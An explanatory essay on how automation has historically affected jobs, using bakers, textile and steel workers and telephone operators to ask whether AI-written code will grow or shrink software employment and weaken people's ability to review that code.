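# What past occupations show about software work under automation, and who will be able to oversee AI-written code

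## What counts as evidence that automation created or destroyed work?

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Some occupations grew after a machine took over their main activity, and others nearly vanished. Software work is now going through such a change. Until recently, people typed nearly all code, the formal instructions that a computer carries out, but AI systems now write much of it at the leading software firms. Will there be more software workers as a result, or fewer? And will enough of them still understand the code to notice when it is wrong?

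Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, reports in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, that as of May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. The Chinese finance site 金融界 reports in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) that a later company filing puts Claude's share of contributions at more than 90% for September 2026.

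These percentages depend heavily on which code is counted. The 80% covers lines merged into production code, while the public estimates of 90% or more by Anthropic's leaders included scripts and experimental code. When the 90% claim came up in 2025, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* by the AI safety group Redwood Research concluded that a minority of teams stood near 90%, while the company average for merged lines was more like 50%. Elsewhere the shares are lower or unknown. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes'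 *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

Even a perfect count would cover only one activity, so estimating the number of jobs from it requires knowing what else the job involves.

### Tasks, occupations and three effects of a machine

A task is one activity, such as writing code or kneading dough. An occupation is the set of tasks a job title covers. A baker, for example, orders flour, kneads, shapes the loaves, watches the oven and serves customers. The core task is the one that takes most of the occupation's time or defines the occupation. Suppose that kneading is the core task in a bakery without machines.

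Now the bakery buys a mixer. Each loaf takes less of a baker's time, so the bakery needs fewer bakers for the same sales. This is displacement, the fall in demand for workers when a machine takes over one of their tasks. The loaf also becomes cheaper to make. If the price drops and customers buy more bread, there is more shaping, baking and selling to do, which is called demand expansion. New tasks may also appear, such as decorating a new line of cakes or repairing the mixers. Economists call this reinstatement when new tasks for people, in the same occupation or elsewhere, offset displacement. The repair job counts as reinstatement, though it may not help a baker who cannot repair mixers.

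The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo formalised displacement and reinstatement in 2019, and Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026) summarises their argument. In their account, the gains need not outweigh the displacement. Acemoglu and Simon Johnson call it "so-so automation" when machines displace workers without making anything much cheaper. Their example is the self-checkout till. The shop employs fewer cashiers and customers do the scanning, but grocery prices stay the same, so no extra demand arises to create work elsewhere.

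AI does 3 of the 30 critical tasks that Google's software engineers perform, according to Ciera Jaspan, who studies their productivity at the company. Jaspan gave this count in an August 2026 interview that Verdecchia and Bogner (2026) published in *Empirical Software Engineering in Practice*, adding that universities have mostly taught those three tasks. The count is unweighted, so it does not show that AI has taken over a tenth of the working week. Writing code may take far more hours than most of the other 27 tasks. Still, the count gives some idea of how much a share of code can differ from a share of a job. Anthropic's figures show a similar gap. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributions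 that month.

### Five outcomes that people confuse

Two people who argue about whether a machine destroyed jobs may be talking about different things. At least five outcomes need separate treatment:

- employment in the occupation, meaning how many people work as bakers at all;
- the fate of incumbents, the people who hold the job when the machine arrives;
- openings for later cohorts, the people who enter the labour market afterwards;
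- wages;
- practice, meaning how much of the automated task people still do themselves.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A town has 100 bakers, who each work 40 hours a week and make 400 loaves. Each baker spends 24 of those hours kneading and 16 on everything else. The bakeries then buy mixers. Each baker still kneads for 2 hours a week, on doughs that the mixers handle badly, and can now shape, bake and sell 950 loaves in the other 38 hours. Cheaper bread raises the town's sales to 114,000 loaves a week.

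| | Before the mixers | After the mixers |
|---|---|---|
| Loaves sold per week | 40,000 | 114,000 |
| Bakers in work | 100 | 120 |
| Hand-kneading per baker per week | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Hand-kneading in the whole town per week | 2,400 hours | 240 hours |

Employment is up by a fifth and practice is down by nine-tenths. A new baker now needs twelve weeks to get the kneading practice that one week used to give. (The growth in employment depends entirely on the sales figure. Had sales merely doubled, about 84 bakers would have been enough.)

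The total of 120 is also consistent with very different outcomes for workers. Perhaps all 100 incumbents stayed and 20 apprentices joined them. Perhaps 50 incumbents lost their jobs when the smaller bakeries closed, and 70 newcomers came in. Or the bakeries may have filled the 20 extra jobs with experienced hotel cooks and taken no apprentices, so the trade grew without admitting young newcomers.

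Automation can also raise or lower wages. If kneading was the difficult part of baking, anyone can do what is left once a machine kneads, and pay drifts down. If the difficult part was judging flour and fermentation, a baker who no longer kneads has more time for the work that customers pay for. The economist David Autor makes this point about AI, in work that Quartz also covers: a machine that simplifies expert work can make the expertise less valuable, while one that complements it can make the expertise more valuable. Average pay is an unreliable measure of which happened, because it also changes with who is employed. If 90 bakers earn $25 an hour and 10 apprentices earn $15, the average is $24. If bakeries stop employing apprentices, the average rises to $25 even though nobody has had a raise.

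Some software workers have kept their jobs but stopped writing code. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had written no code for more than two months by January 2026. An employment survey would record no change in his job, even though he had stopped practicing its core task. Favaro and Clark quote another Anthropic employee who had gone about five months without writing code.

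Hiring at Anthropic shows why later cohorts should be counted separately. *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (杨, 2026) reports that between early 2025 and 2026, junior staff fell from 21% to 14% of the company's technical employees and from 27% to 9% of its technical hires. These are shares, so if the company hired three times as many technical people in total, it took on as many juniors as before. The number of places matters more to a graduate looking for work, and it can't be calculated from the percentages alone.

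### What censuses and surveys can show

For most past occupations, the evidence is a census or labour survey, in which people state their job and statisticians sort the answers into a list of occupations. These records are useful for counting workers over long periods. They usually give age as well, which helps with later cohorts. If the number of bakers under 25 shrinks while the number over 40 holds steady, the trade has probably stopped recruiting. The records are less useful for incumbents, because two successive censuses count different sets of bakers. To learn what became of the first set, a historian has to find the same individuals in both. The records normally don't cover practice, such as how many hours a baker spends kneading.

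Job titles also change their meaning. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations by hand. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations whose job titles or tasks changed. That can be evidence of reinstatement, since many of the changes were new work. It is equally a reason for caution with long data series, because an occupation may keep the same title for decades while the work changes.

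Tasks also move between job titles. When a supermarket assistant bakes bread from frozen dough, the census counts a shop worker. A historian who looked only at bakers would conclude that a machine had eliminated work that had in part moved to a different occupation at different pay. Software is prone to this problem because US statistics separate programmers, who write code to other people's designs, from software developers, who also work out what users need and design the software. An employer can move someone from one category to the other with a new contract, without changing their daily work.

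Whether one counts jobs across the economy or in a single occupation matters as much. In 1900 about 41% of the US workforce farmed, and by 2000 about 2% did. Quartz treats this as a success for the economy as a whole, which absorbed the workers into manufacturing, services and new professions. But farming collapsed as an occupation, with the number of self-employed and family farmworkers falling from 7.6 million in 1950 to 2.06 million in 2000. Only that collapse bears on whether someone should train as a farmer. Much of the reassurance people draw from history concerns total employment, which does not show what will happen to any one occupation.

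Even if the titles are stable and the unit is right, a rise or fall in jobs after a machine arrives does not show that the machine caused it. The 20 extra bakers in the invented town may owe their jobs to a growing population. Testing this requires a comparison group. Suppose a neighbouring town bought no mixers, grew just as fast, and went from 100 bakers to 130. Then the first town appears to have 10 fewer bakers than it would have had without mixers, even though its headcount rose. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It becomes unreliable if the mixers also affected the second town. For example, if cheap bread from the first town undercut bakers in the second, the second town no longer shows what would have happened without mixers.

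Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, apply a version of this method to software. Their data cover 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different dates. Firms that had not yet adopted the tools can therefore be used to estimate what adopters would have done without them. Coding productivity rose, but the gain did not fully carry through to the amount of software produced or to employment. For AI agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own, Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall to code review, in which somebody checks a change before it goes into the codebase. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

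Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't gives much better evidence about cause than a national headcount, but it is narrower. It can miss effects that AI has on all the firms at once, such as lowering the general price of software or persuading students to choose another degree. The adopters may also have taken customers from the firms they are compared with.

Researchers who cannot arrange a controlled comparison often have only before-and-after figures. The Google researchers whom Verdecchia and Bogner interviewed can rarely run experiments on working engineers, so they compare periods, or match engineers who changed something with similar engineers who did not. Their experience shows why comparing periods alone can mislead. The World Cup measurably changed engineering productivity in certain places at certain times, and the pandemic mattered at least as much as deliberate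 changes to engineering. Records from the 1920s or the 1980s also reflect outside events, such as depressions, wars and changes in schooling.

### Two opposed readings of history

On one reading of the past, cheaper software will need more developers. On this view, automation lowers the cost of a product, people want far more of it, and the occupation grows around the tasks that remain. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) quotes a milder claim from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells Claude. He says that if Claude writes 90% of the code, "you need just as many software engineers" to edit, write the hardest tenth and supervise the models.

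The claim that automation created work in an occupation needs evidence of growth in that same occupation, since new jobs elsewhere in the economy would not be enough. It also needs evidence that purchases rose faster than the labour in each unit fell, which depends on how strongly buyers respond to price. Demand for software might have to grow a great deal to meet that condition. The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If lines of code measured output, the company would need 8 times the demand to keep the same number of engineers busy. Favaro and Clark say that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median estimate was about 4 times the output, and Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower. A smaller gain would require less growth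 in demand. People also have to do the additional work, because higher demand creates few jobs if machines meet it.

The opposing view is that coders will lose their jobs to automation, like the switchboard operators who connected telephone calls by hand until automatic exchanges replaced them. Its proponents must show that too little work will remain once the core task is automated, or that machines will take over the rest too. They must also show that demand for software will not grow fast enough to compensate. A falling headcount would not be enough by itself. It would have to fall further than in comparable occupations that AI had not affected, and the work would have to have disappeared rather than moved to people with other job titles.

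Jaspan's 27 remaining tasks count against this reading for now, but the trend supports it. On the most open-ended problems that Anthropic's staff give Claude, its success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. Favaro and Clark still find large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose, but they think models may simply acquire that judgement later. Most machines in the historical record were confined to bounded tasks; a mixer, for example, could not go on to run the oven. How well their record applies to software depends on whether AI stops taking over tasks at some point in the list of 30.

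Both readings are about how many people will have jobs, and practice could decline under either. Yet the need to read code critically has, if anything, grown. Anthropic reports that human review became a new bottleneck once Claude produced more code, and Chen and Stratton found something similar across the firms they studied. These reviewers mostly learned to judge code when they still wrote it.

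## When does automating a task increase the number of workers?

Whether rising demand creates more jobs than automation displaces depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. For example, if a 1% price cut raises sales by 2%, the elasticity is 2. Under simple assumptions, automation adds jobs when the elasticity is above one (elastic demand) and removes them when it is below one (inelastic demand).

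### Why the border is at one

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, derives the result in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), with cloth as the product. Say that a weaver makes A yards an hour and that all weavers together work L hours, so output is A × L. Labour is the only cost, and competition forces firms to pass every saving on to buyers. The price of a yard, p, is then the hourly wage divided by A. At that price buyers want a quantity D(p), and firms make exactly that much:

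D(p) = A × L, and therefore L = D(p) / A

If A rises by 1%, the price falls by about 1%, so purchases grow by ε percent, where ε is the elasticity. Each yard also takes about 1% less labour, so total hours change by roughly ε − 1 percent. Hours grow by 1% if the elasticity is 2 and shrink by half a percent if it is 0.5.

Looking at total spending gives the same answer. If labour is the only cost, all spending goes to wages, so hours worked equal total spending divided by the hourly wage. At an elasticity of one, a 1% fall in price leads people to buy 1% more, so total spending stays the same. Cheaper cloth therefore creates work for weavers only if people spend more on cloth in total. In the invented town of bakers, mixers cut the labour in a loaf by 58% and sales rose to 2.85 times their old level. If bread prices fell in proportion to labour, the elasticity was about 1.2, which is why the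 town gained 20 bakers.

### A unit of software that takes 100 hours

Suppose a unit of software takes 100 hours of work, with 40 spent on coding and 60 on finding out what users need, designing, testing and reviewing. AI cuts the coding to 4 hours and doesn't change the rest, so the unit now takes 64 hours and its price falls by 36%. If buyers previously bought one unit, the outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand as follows.

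| | Units sold | Total hours | Coding hours | Other hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.00 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| After AI, elasticity 0.5 | 1.25 | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| After AI, elasticity 1 | 1.56 | 100 | 6 | 94 |
| After AI, elasticity 1.5 | 1.95 | 125 | 8 | 117 |

(For a price cut this large, multiplying 36% by the elasticity gives the wrong answer, because the elasticity applies afresh to each successive cut of 1%. The sales figures come from raising 0.64 to the power −ε.)

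At an elasticity of 1.5, the total work for people grows by a quarter, but coding still shrinks, as kneading did in the bakers' town. It falls from 40 hours to about 8. For coding to return to 40 hours, buyers would have to buy ten times as many units as before, which requires an elasticity above 5.

The AI also costs money, say the equivalent of 10 hours' wages per unit. The price then falls to 74% of its old level, while the labour in each unit still falls to 64%. Because the price falls less than the labour, sales no longer grow enough at an elasticity of one to keep total hours constant, and hours fall to 86% of their old level. Hours stay constant where 0.74 raised to the power ε equals 0.64, which gives an elasticity of about 1.5.

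A bill of ten hours is large by current standards. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts the cost of AI coding tools at $100 to $250 a month for moderate use and $500 to $2,000 for heavy use of agents. Assuming a developer costs $12,000 a month, the bill in the example is nearly $1,900, close to the top of the heavy-use range. At $250 a month, the break-even elasticity would be only about 1.05.

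The profits software firms keep can affect employment more than the cost of AI does. If firms have little competition and pass only half of the saving on to buyers, the price falls by 18%. Demand then needs a price elasticity of about 2.2 to keep employment from falling, even if the AI is free.

### Cloth, steel and cars over two centuries

Bessen's *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run* uses up to two hundred years of figures on the American cotton textile, steel and motor industries to show how demand behaved in practice. He measures output in yards of cloth, tons of steel, and numbers of cars and trucks. He calculates consumption per person by adding net imports to output and dividing by the population, and measures productivity as output per hour of production labour.

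In all three industries, employment rose for decades and then fell, while productivity climbed throughout. During the nineteenth century, labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Imports aside, producing that much cloth took more than three times as much labour. Population growth accounts for part of the rise in consumption, so Bessen estimates demand per person. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers in the United States fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in broadwoven textiles and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in primary steel.

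Bessen argues that the elasticity of demand determines whether the number of jobs rises or falls, while productivity growth affects only how fast it changes. He points out that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates in the nineteenth century, when jobs were increasing, and in the late twentieth, when they were disappearing, so faster automation does not explain why employment began to fall.

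Bessen bases his explanation of the change in elasticity on the many uses of a product. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothing, and families made much of their cloth at home. Lower prices let people fill a large unmet need. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, as well as curtains and upholstery, so they bought little more when prices fell further.

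A small example shows how this makes jobs rise and then fall. Suppose a village has 100 possible uses for a bolt of cloth, worth $1, $2 and so on up to $100. The villagers buy a bolt for every use worth more than the price. At $80 they buy 20 bolts and spend $1,600. At $50 they buy 50 bolts and spend $2,500. At $20 they buy 80 bolts and spend $1,600 again. Since this spending pays wages, employment rises by more than half as the price falls to $50, then returns to its starting level at $20, even though the villagers' tastes have not changed.

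Bessen's model refines the village example. It assumes that the values of uses follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. He fits the model to consumption per person, and the main version uses labour productivity as the only explanatory variable. He gets the following elasticities, which he calls very rough.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity | Productivity growth per year |
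|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) | 2.9% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) | 2.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) | 1.4% |

The economic historian Robert Zevin had earlier guessed about 2.5 for cotton cloth at the start of the period, close to Bessen's estimate.

Weaving shows how far automation can go while jobs still grow. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen 2015) reports that power looms automated 98% of the labour needed for a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of factory weaving jobs increased. Bessen's earlier *More Machines or Better Machines?* (2008) gives a smaller gain. An American weaver with seven or eight power looms in 1902 produced over 25 times as much comparable cloth per hour as a weaver with one handloom in 1802, a labour saving of over 96%. For the number of weavers to rise, demand for cloth had to grow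 even more than output per weaver.

The power loom also left people with important work. It raised and lowered the threads and passed the shuttle through them, but the weaver still replaced empty bobbins, mended broken yarn and spotted faults before they ruined the cloth. A novice might keep a loom running only 20% of the time. Bessen found in *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (2012) that much of the century's growth in output per hour came from better workers, who needed less time to monitor their looms.

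None of this helped hand weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe how a smaller number of power-loom workers, paid less and working in dangerous conditions, displaced several hundred thousand skilled artisan weavers within a few decades. The real wages of British handloom weavers dropped to about a quarter of their peak and then fell further, according to the Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). Hundreds of thousands stayed in the trade anyway, partly because they disliked factory conditions and the loss of autonomy. There is much less of this in the American record, because home production of cotton cloth in 1820 amounted to the work of only 5,600 full-time workers, by Bessen's estimate. Where many people already work in a craft, automation can ruin their livelihoods even if demand for the product is elastic.

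### How well the evidence supports the argument

Trade partly explains the late job losses. When Americans bought foreign-made shirts and machines, they consumed cloth and steel that the domestic figures didn't count. Bessen therefore stops estimating demand for textiles in 1995 and for steel in 1982, and employment after those years falls below what his model predicts. He argues that most of the decline since the 1950s came before extensive globalisation. He may well be right, but the fall from 300,000 textile workers to 16,000 runs to 2011, so part of it was due to imports rather than to people having all the cloth they wanted.

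The effect of rising incomes is hard to separate from that of falling prices, because people buy more cloth when it gets cheaper and when they get richer, and both happened between 1810 and 2011. Bessen argues that the price change was far bigger, since real income per head rose thirtyfold while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold. But his main estimates use only productivity, which assumes that a 1% rise in wages affects purchases as much as a 1% fall in price. When he relaxes that assumption, he finds no significant difference between the two effects, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large one. This matters for software because the historical elasticities describe what happened as cloth became cheaper and buyers became richer over generations, whereas a fall in software prices over three or four years would come without most of that income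 growth.

The close statistical fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. The model accounts for at least 98% of the variation in consumption per person in each industry, but consumption and productivity both moved in one direction for a century, as did the size of cities, railway networks and much else. When Bessen replaced productivity with the calendar year in a simpler version of the model, the predictions for textiles and steel barely changed. He takes this as reassurance that demand shocks did not distort the results, but it also means that another steady trend could have fitted nearly as well. All three industries were also leading industries, which people remember because they grew, so they can show that automation and job growth are compatible but not how often they occur together.

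Automation must also stay partial, because if a machine does everything, no amount of demand creates work for people. Bessen regards complete automation as rare and attributes the loss of only one of some 270 occupations in the 1950 US census to it. But the 100-hour example shows that nearly complete automation can also remove most of the work. The elasticity is still 1.5 and the AI bill is still 10 hours' wages, but AI now takes over more than coding. If people still work 10 hours on each unit, total hours come to 112, slightly more than before AI. If they work only 1 hour on each unit, the total falls to 27, because the price can't fall below the AI bill, so sales can't grow enough to make up for the lost labour. Without the bill, the total would be 1,000 hours. Bessen's conclusion that faster technical change means faster job growth when demand is elastic therefore depends heavily on the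 assumption that labour makes up nearly all of the cost.

Even somebody who accepts the whole model would struggle to use it as a forecast, because the turning point is only obvious afterwards. The fitted curves include a saturation level, the amount that people would consume if the product cost nothing. Working through Bessen's published estimates, the elasticity drops below one when consumption reaches about 24% of saturation for cotton cloth, 52% for steel and 70% for motor vehicles. So an industry can be three-quarters short of its eventual market and already past the turn. (Employment can keep growing for a while after that if the population does.)

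Bessen limits his own forecasts to ten or twenty years because markets may saturate after that. AI could saturate them sooner. Cutting labor from 100 hours per unit to 64 takes about fifteen years at the pace of nineteenth-century cotton mills, and AI coding tools might do it in two or three. But Bessen notes that past predictions of technological unemployment reliably missed the major new uses of technology. New uses expand the potential market and move the turning point further away.

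### What is known about demand for software

Bessen thinks software is still on the rising part of the curve. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026), he estimates that the real output of American software has grown about 9.3% a year. Output per developer grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% from 2022 to 2025. Output grew faster than productivity, so the number of developers rose. Bessen infers that demand has been elastic for decades and sees no reason why another 50% gain in productivity would not add jobs too.

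Dividing 9.3 by 3.9 gives an elasticity of 2.4 only if lower prices caused all the growth in demand since 2003, including purchases people made because they had acquired a smartphone or moved their business online. If demand would have grown by 5% a year with no fall in price, the remaining 4.3 points divided by 3.9 give an elasticity of 1.1. If it would have grown by 6%, the elasticity is about 0.85. The same growth rates are therefore consistent with automation creating jobs and with automation destroying jobs that other sources of demand then replaced. In the second case, employment would hold up only as long as those other sources kept growing. Bessen's figures show that total demand has so far grown faster than productivity, which is what matters for the number of jobs up to now, but they are much weaker evidence of what a sudden AI-driven price cut would do.

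Evidence from the AI years is more directly relevant, though it doesn't measure the elasticity either. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools raised commits, which are recorded bundles of code changes, by 180%, but raised releases of finished software by only 30%. If a developer ships 30% more, the labour in each release falls by 23%, so prices should fall far less than the growth in code suggests.

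Demirer and colleagues also looked at what users did, in four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. New apps have multiplied since mid-2025, most sharply on the App Store and the Chrome Web Store. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. For consumer apps, then, there is little sign so far of a large unmet need. But many apps are free, so people's spare time may limit use more than price does, and the data leave out enterprise software and the programs that companies write for themselves. (The paper also reports an elasticity of 0.25, but that one describes how easily AI output can replace human effort in production. It has nothing to do with how buyers respond to prices.)

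Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms as they adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Firms whose scheduled contract reviews with GitHub happened to come earlier tended to adopt Copilot earlier, so firms with later reviews make a good comparison group. A year after the review, adoption had cut quarterly hiring of technical staff by 29%, with no detectable change in the total number of technical staff. These results show the net effect of firms needing fewer hours for each piece of software and producing more software.

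A single firm usually faces more elastic demand than its whole industry, because it can also win customers from its rivals. If cheaper software quickly led to more work, these firms should have been among the first to need extra people, but they didn't need them in the first year. But a year is a short time for a firm to develop and sell new products, and the data end in June 2025, before the more capable coding agents had spread through large companies.

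Sales have also become a less reliable measure of demand, since customers can now make some software themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had forgone at least one software purchase because it could build the functionality with coding agents. The survey doesn't give the amount of spending involved, and purchased software meanwhile gained share in US investment. If a hospital builds its own scheduling tool instead of buying one, it uses more software but sales figures fall, so an elasticity of demand calculated from sales would be too low. The effect on developers' jobs depends on whether the hospital needed a developer to build the tool.

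AI can also remove the need for a product. The clearest cases are Chegg, which sells homework help, and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Normal Tech's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* notes that both have laid off workers after AI reduced demand for what they offer. Stack Overflow received 986 new questions in September 2026, and Malo and colleagues put the fall since 2022 at 99.1%, although the decline began years before ChatGPT. Bessen's model assumes that a product has no close substitute whose price is changing quickly. That was a fair assumption for cotton cloth, since its substitutes, wool and linen, improved slowly, but it is doubtful for any program whose job a general AI model can do on request.

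### The Jevons paradox

People who expect cheap code to create jobs often appeal to the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption. Each engine would need less coal for the same work, but steam power would become so much cheaper that people would use far more of it. In the software version, developers' hours correspond to coal and software corresponds to steam power. This is the same argument that Bessen makes about weavers, and it has the same condition. Total coal use rises only if demand for steam power is elastic enough. If coal were the only cost of steam power, the elasticity would again have to be above one.

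The term "Jevons paradox" therefore describes an outcome and gives no reason to expect it in a particular market. Productivity in American cotton textiles rose throughout the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, but the industry fit the paradox for most of the nineteenth and contradicted it in the late twentieth. In 1958, someone could have cited a century of growth to argue that the paradox would protect the 300,000 textile workers, and would have been wrong.

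A surge of new software does not prove that Jevons' paradox applies to software work, though supporters sometimes treat it as proof. The paradox is about the input, so the hours that people work on software would have to rise. The software company HatchWorks reports that Apple's App Store grew by 160,000 apps in 2025, to 2.28 million, and calls this "Jevons' Paradox made visible." But a count of apps includes neither hours nor prices, and Demirer and colleagues found that the wave of new apps brought no increase in total use. To estimate the elasticity, a researcher would need a fall in software prices unrelated to changes in demand, and a record of how much more software people then used, including what they built for themselves.

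## What happened to telephone operators when switching was automated?

Telephone operators are the standard example of workers replaced by a machine. Americans made about 5 billion telephone calls in 1902 and 34 billion in 1937, but once a machine could connect a local call, extra local calls created no more work for operators. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross have pieced together what happened to the women who did this work from census records, local newspapers and the archives of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network.

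### The work of connecting calls

Every subscriber's line ran to a switchboard at the local exchange. When a light showed that a caller was waiting, an operator asked for the number and plugged a wire into the matching jack. In a small town she could complete the call herself. In a large city she usually passed it to a second operator, who rang the other subscriber, and sometimes a third linked two exchanges. An operator who answered callers might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour at busy times, while also timing calls and writing billing tickets.

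Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, argue that AT&T's need for operators grew faster than its number of subscribers because calls became harder to connect as the network grew. N subscribers can be paired in N(N − 1)/2 ways, so 100 subscribers make 4,950 possible connections and 45,000 make more than a billion. Operators only had to make the connections that callers asked for, but in a bigger network they had more jacks to reach and more exchange names to learn, and more calls needed several operators. An internal memo of 1930 warned that, if growth continued, the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

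National figures show a weaker trend. The telephone industry employed 7.8 women per million calls in 1917 and 8.4 in 1922, but its total staff per million calls had fallen since 1902. Rising switching costs were probably a problem mainly in big cities.

AT&T hired mostly young, white, American-born women as operators. According to the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, telephone companies thought women were more polite and patient than the boys they had employed at first, and women were also cheaper to employ. In 1920, about 4% of working women in this group were operators. As many as 40% of operators left each year, so many more women held the job at some point. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14% of white women born in the US around 1900 did.

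### How dial service removed the work, city by city

With a dial telephone, callers connect themselves. Each turn of the dial sends electrical pulses that move switches at the exchange until the circuit reaches the right line. AT&T's engineers expected dialling to cut the number of operators by 70 to 80%. The remaining operators would handle long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

An exchange needed two or three years to prepare for dial service, but the change itself took minutes. Technicians cut the wires to the manual switchboards and connected the lines to automatic switches, usually at midnight on a Saturday. AT&T's regional companies chose the dates of these "cutovers", so similar cities switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

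Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing for a difference-in-differences comparison between cities that had a cutover and cities of similar size that still had operators. They studied 2,846 cities that had at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had a cutover by 1940. They left out larger cities because those usually converted one neighbourhood at a time. They dated the cutovers by reviewing over 26,000 newspaper pages and took employment from the complete US censuses of 1910 to 1940. Young women's employment had followed similar paths in both groups before the cutovers, which makes the results more credible.

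After a cutover to automatic switching, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80% and did not recover. The lower end of that range is safer, since the companion paper's average estimates amount to a fall of about 41% for operators aged 16 to 25 and 28% for older ones. Either way, nearly 2% of all the jobs held by young white, American-born women in these cities disappeared.

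The national headcount did not show this for years. The census counted 135,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, even though 32% of AT&T's telephones had dials by then. The count fell to 153,000 in 1940, but ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article on an engineering history wiki, puts the peak at more than 350,000 AT&T operators in the late 1940s. (The two sources may define operators differently.) Conversable Economist's *Telephone Operators the Elimination of a Job* (2024) notes that the number is now nearly zero. The change showed earlier in the operators' ages than in their number. Women aged 16 to 25 made up about 70% of the industry's operators in 1910 and 28% in 1940.

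### Operators who already had the job

To learn what happened to women who were already operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in two censuses. Historians usually trace only men, because most women changed their surname when they married. Suppose Ada Brown, an operator in 1920, married in 1924 and became Ada Olson. A search for Ada Brown in the 1930 census would find nobody, or the wrong person. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used FamilySearch, a public genealogy site where people attach census and marriage records to their ancestors' pages. A grandchild who knows that Ada Brown became Ada Olson may already have linked her two census records.

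This let them follow 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, about a sixth of the operators they started with. They gave more weight to the kinds of women the method tended to miss, but could correct only for traits recorded in the first census. Women who never had children have no descendants to build a page for them, so the sample probably still includes too few of these women. Some of them may have been the most likely to stay in the job for life.

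Feigenbaum and Gross matched operators with other working women of similar age and the same marital status from the same neighbourhood, to account for local slumps that hurt all women. The table shows how much a cutover changed an operator's chance of each outcome ten years later, in percentage points. The ranges come from two versions of the comparison.

| Age at the first census | Still an operator in the telephone industry | Working at all |
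|---|---|---|
| 16–20 | −5 | −3 to −4 |
| 21–25 | −7 to −8 | −3 |
| 26 and over | −12 to −14 | −7 to −8 |

The loss of employment is statistically clear in both versions only for the oldest group. More than half of the older women displaced by dial service had stopped working altogether. Few incumbent operators of any age found related jobs. Their chance of having a different job in the telephone industry rose by about one percentage point, and their chance of running a private switchboard, such as a hotel's, hardly changed.

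Women who still worked were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. On average, their occupations paid about 5% less than they would have without the cutover. Older women did not lose more than younger ones on this measure. The measure uses each occupation's typical pay in 1940, so it misses any woman who took a pay cut without changing occupation.

These effects may look small for the loss of a whole line of work. In *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) suggest that this is because so many operators would have left anyway. Only about 41% of the women they traced, counting operators and neighbours together, were still working ten years later. The same kind of automation would displace many more existing workers in an occupation where people normally stay for thirty years.

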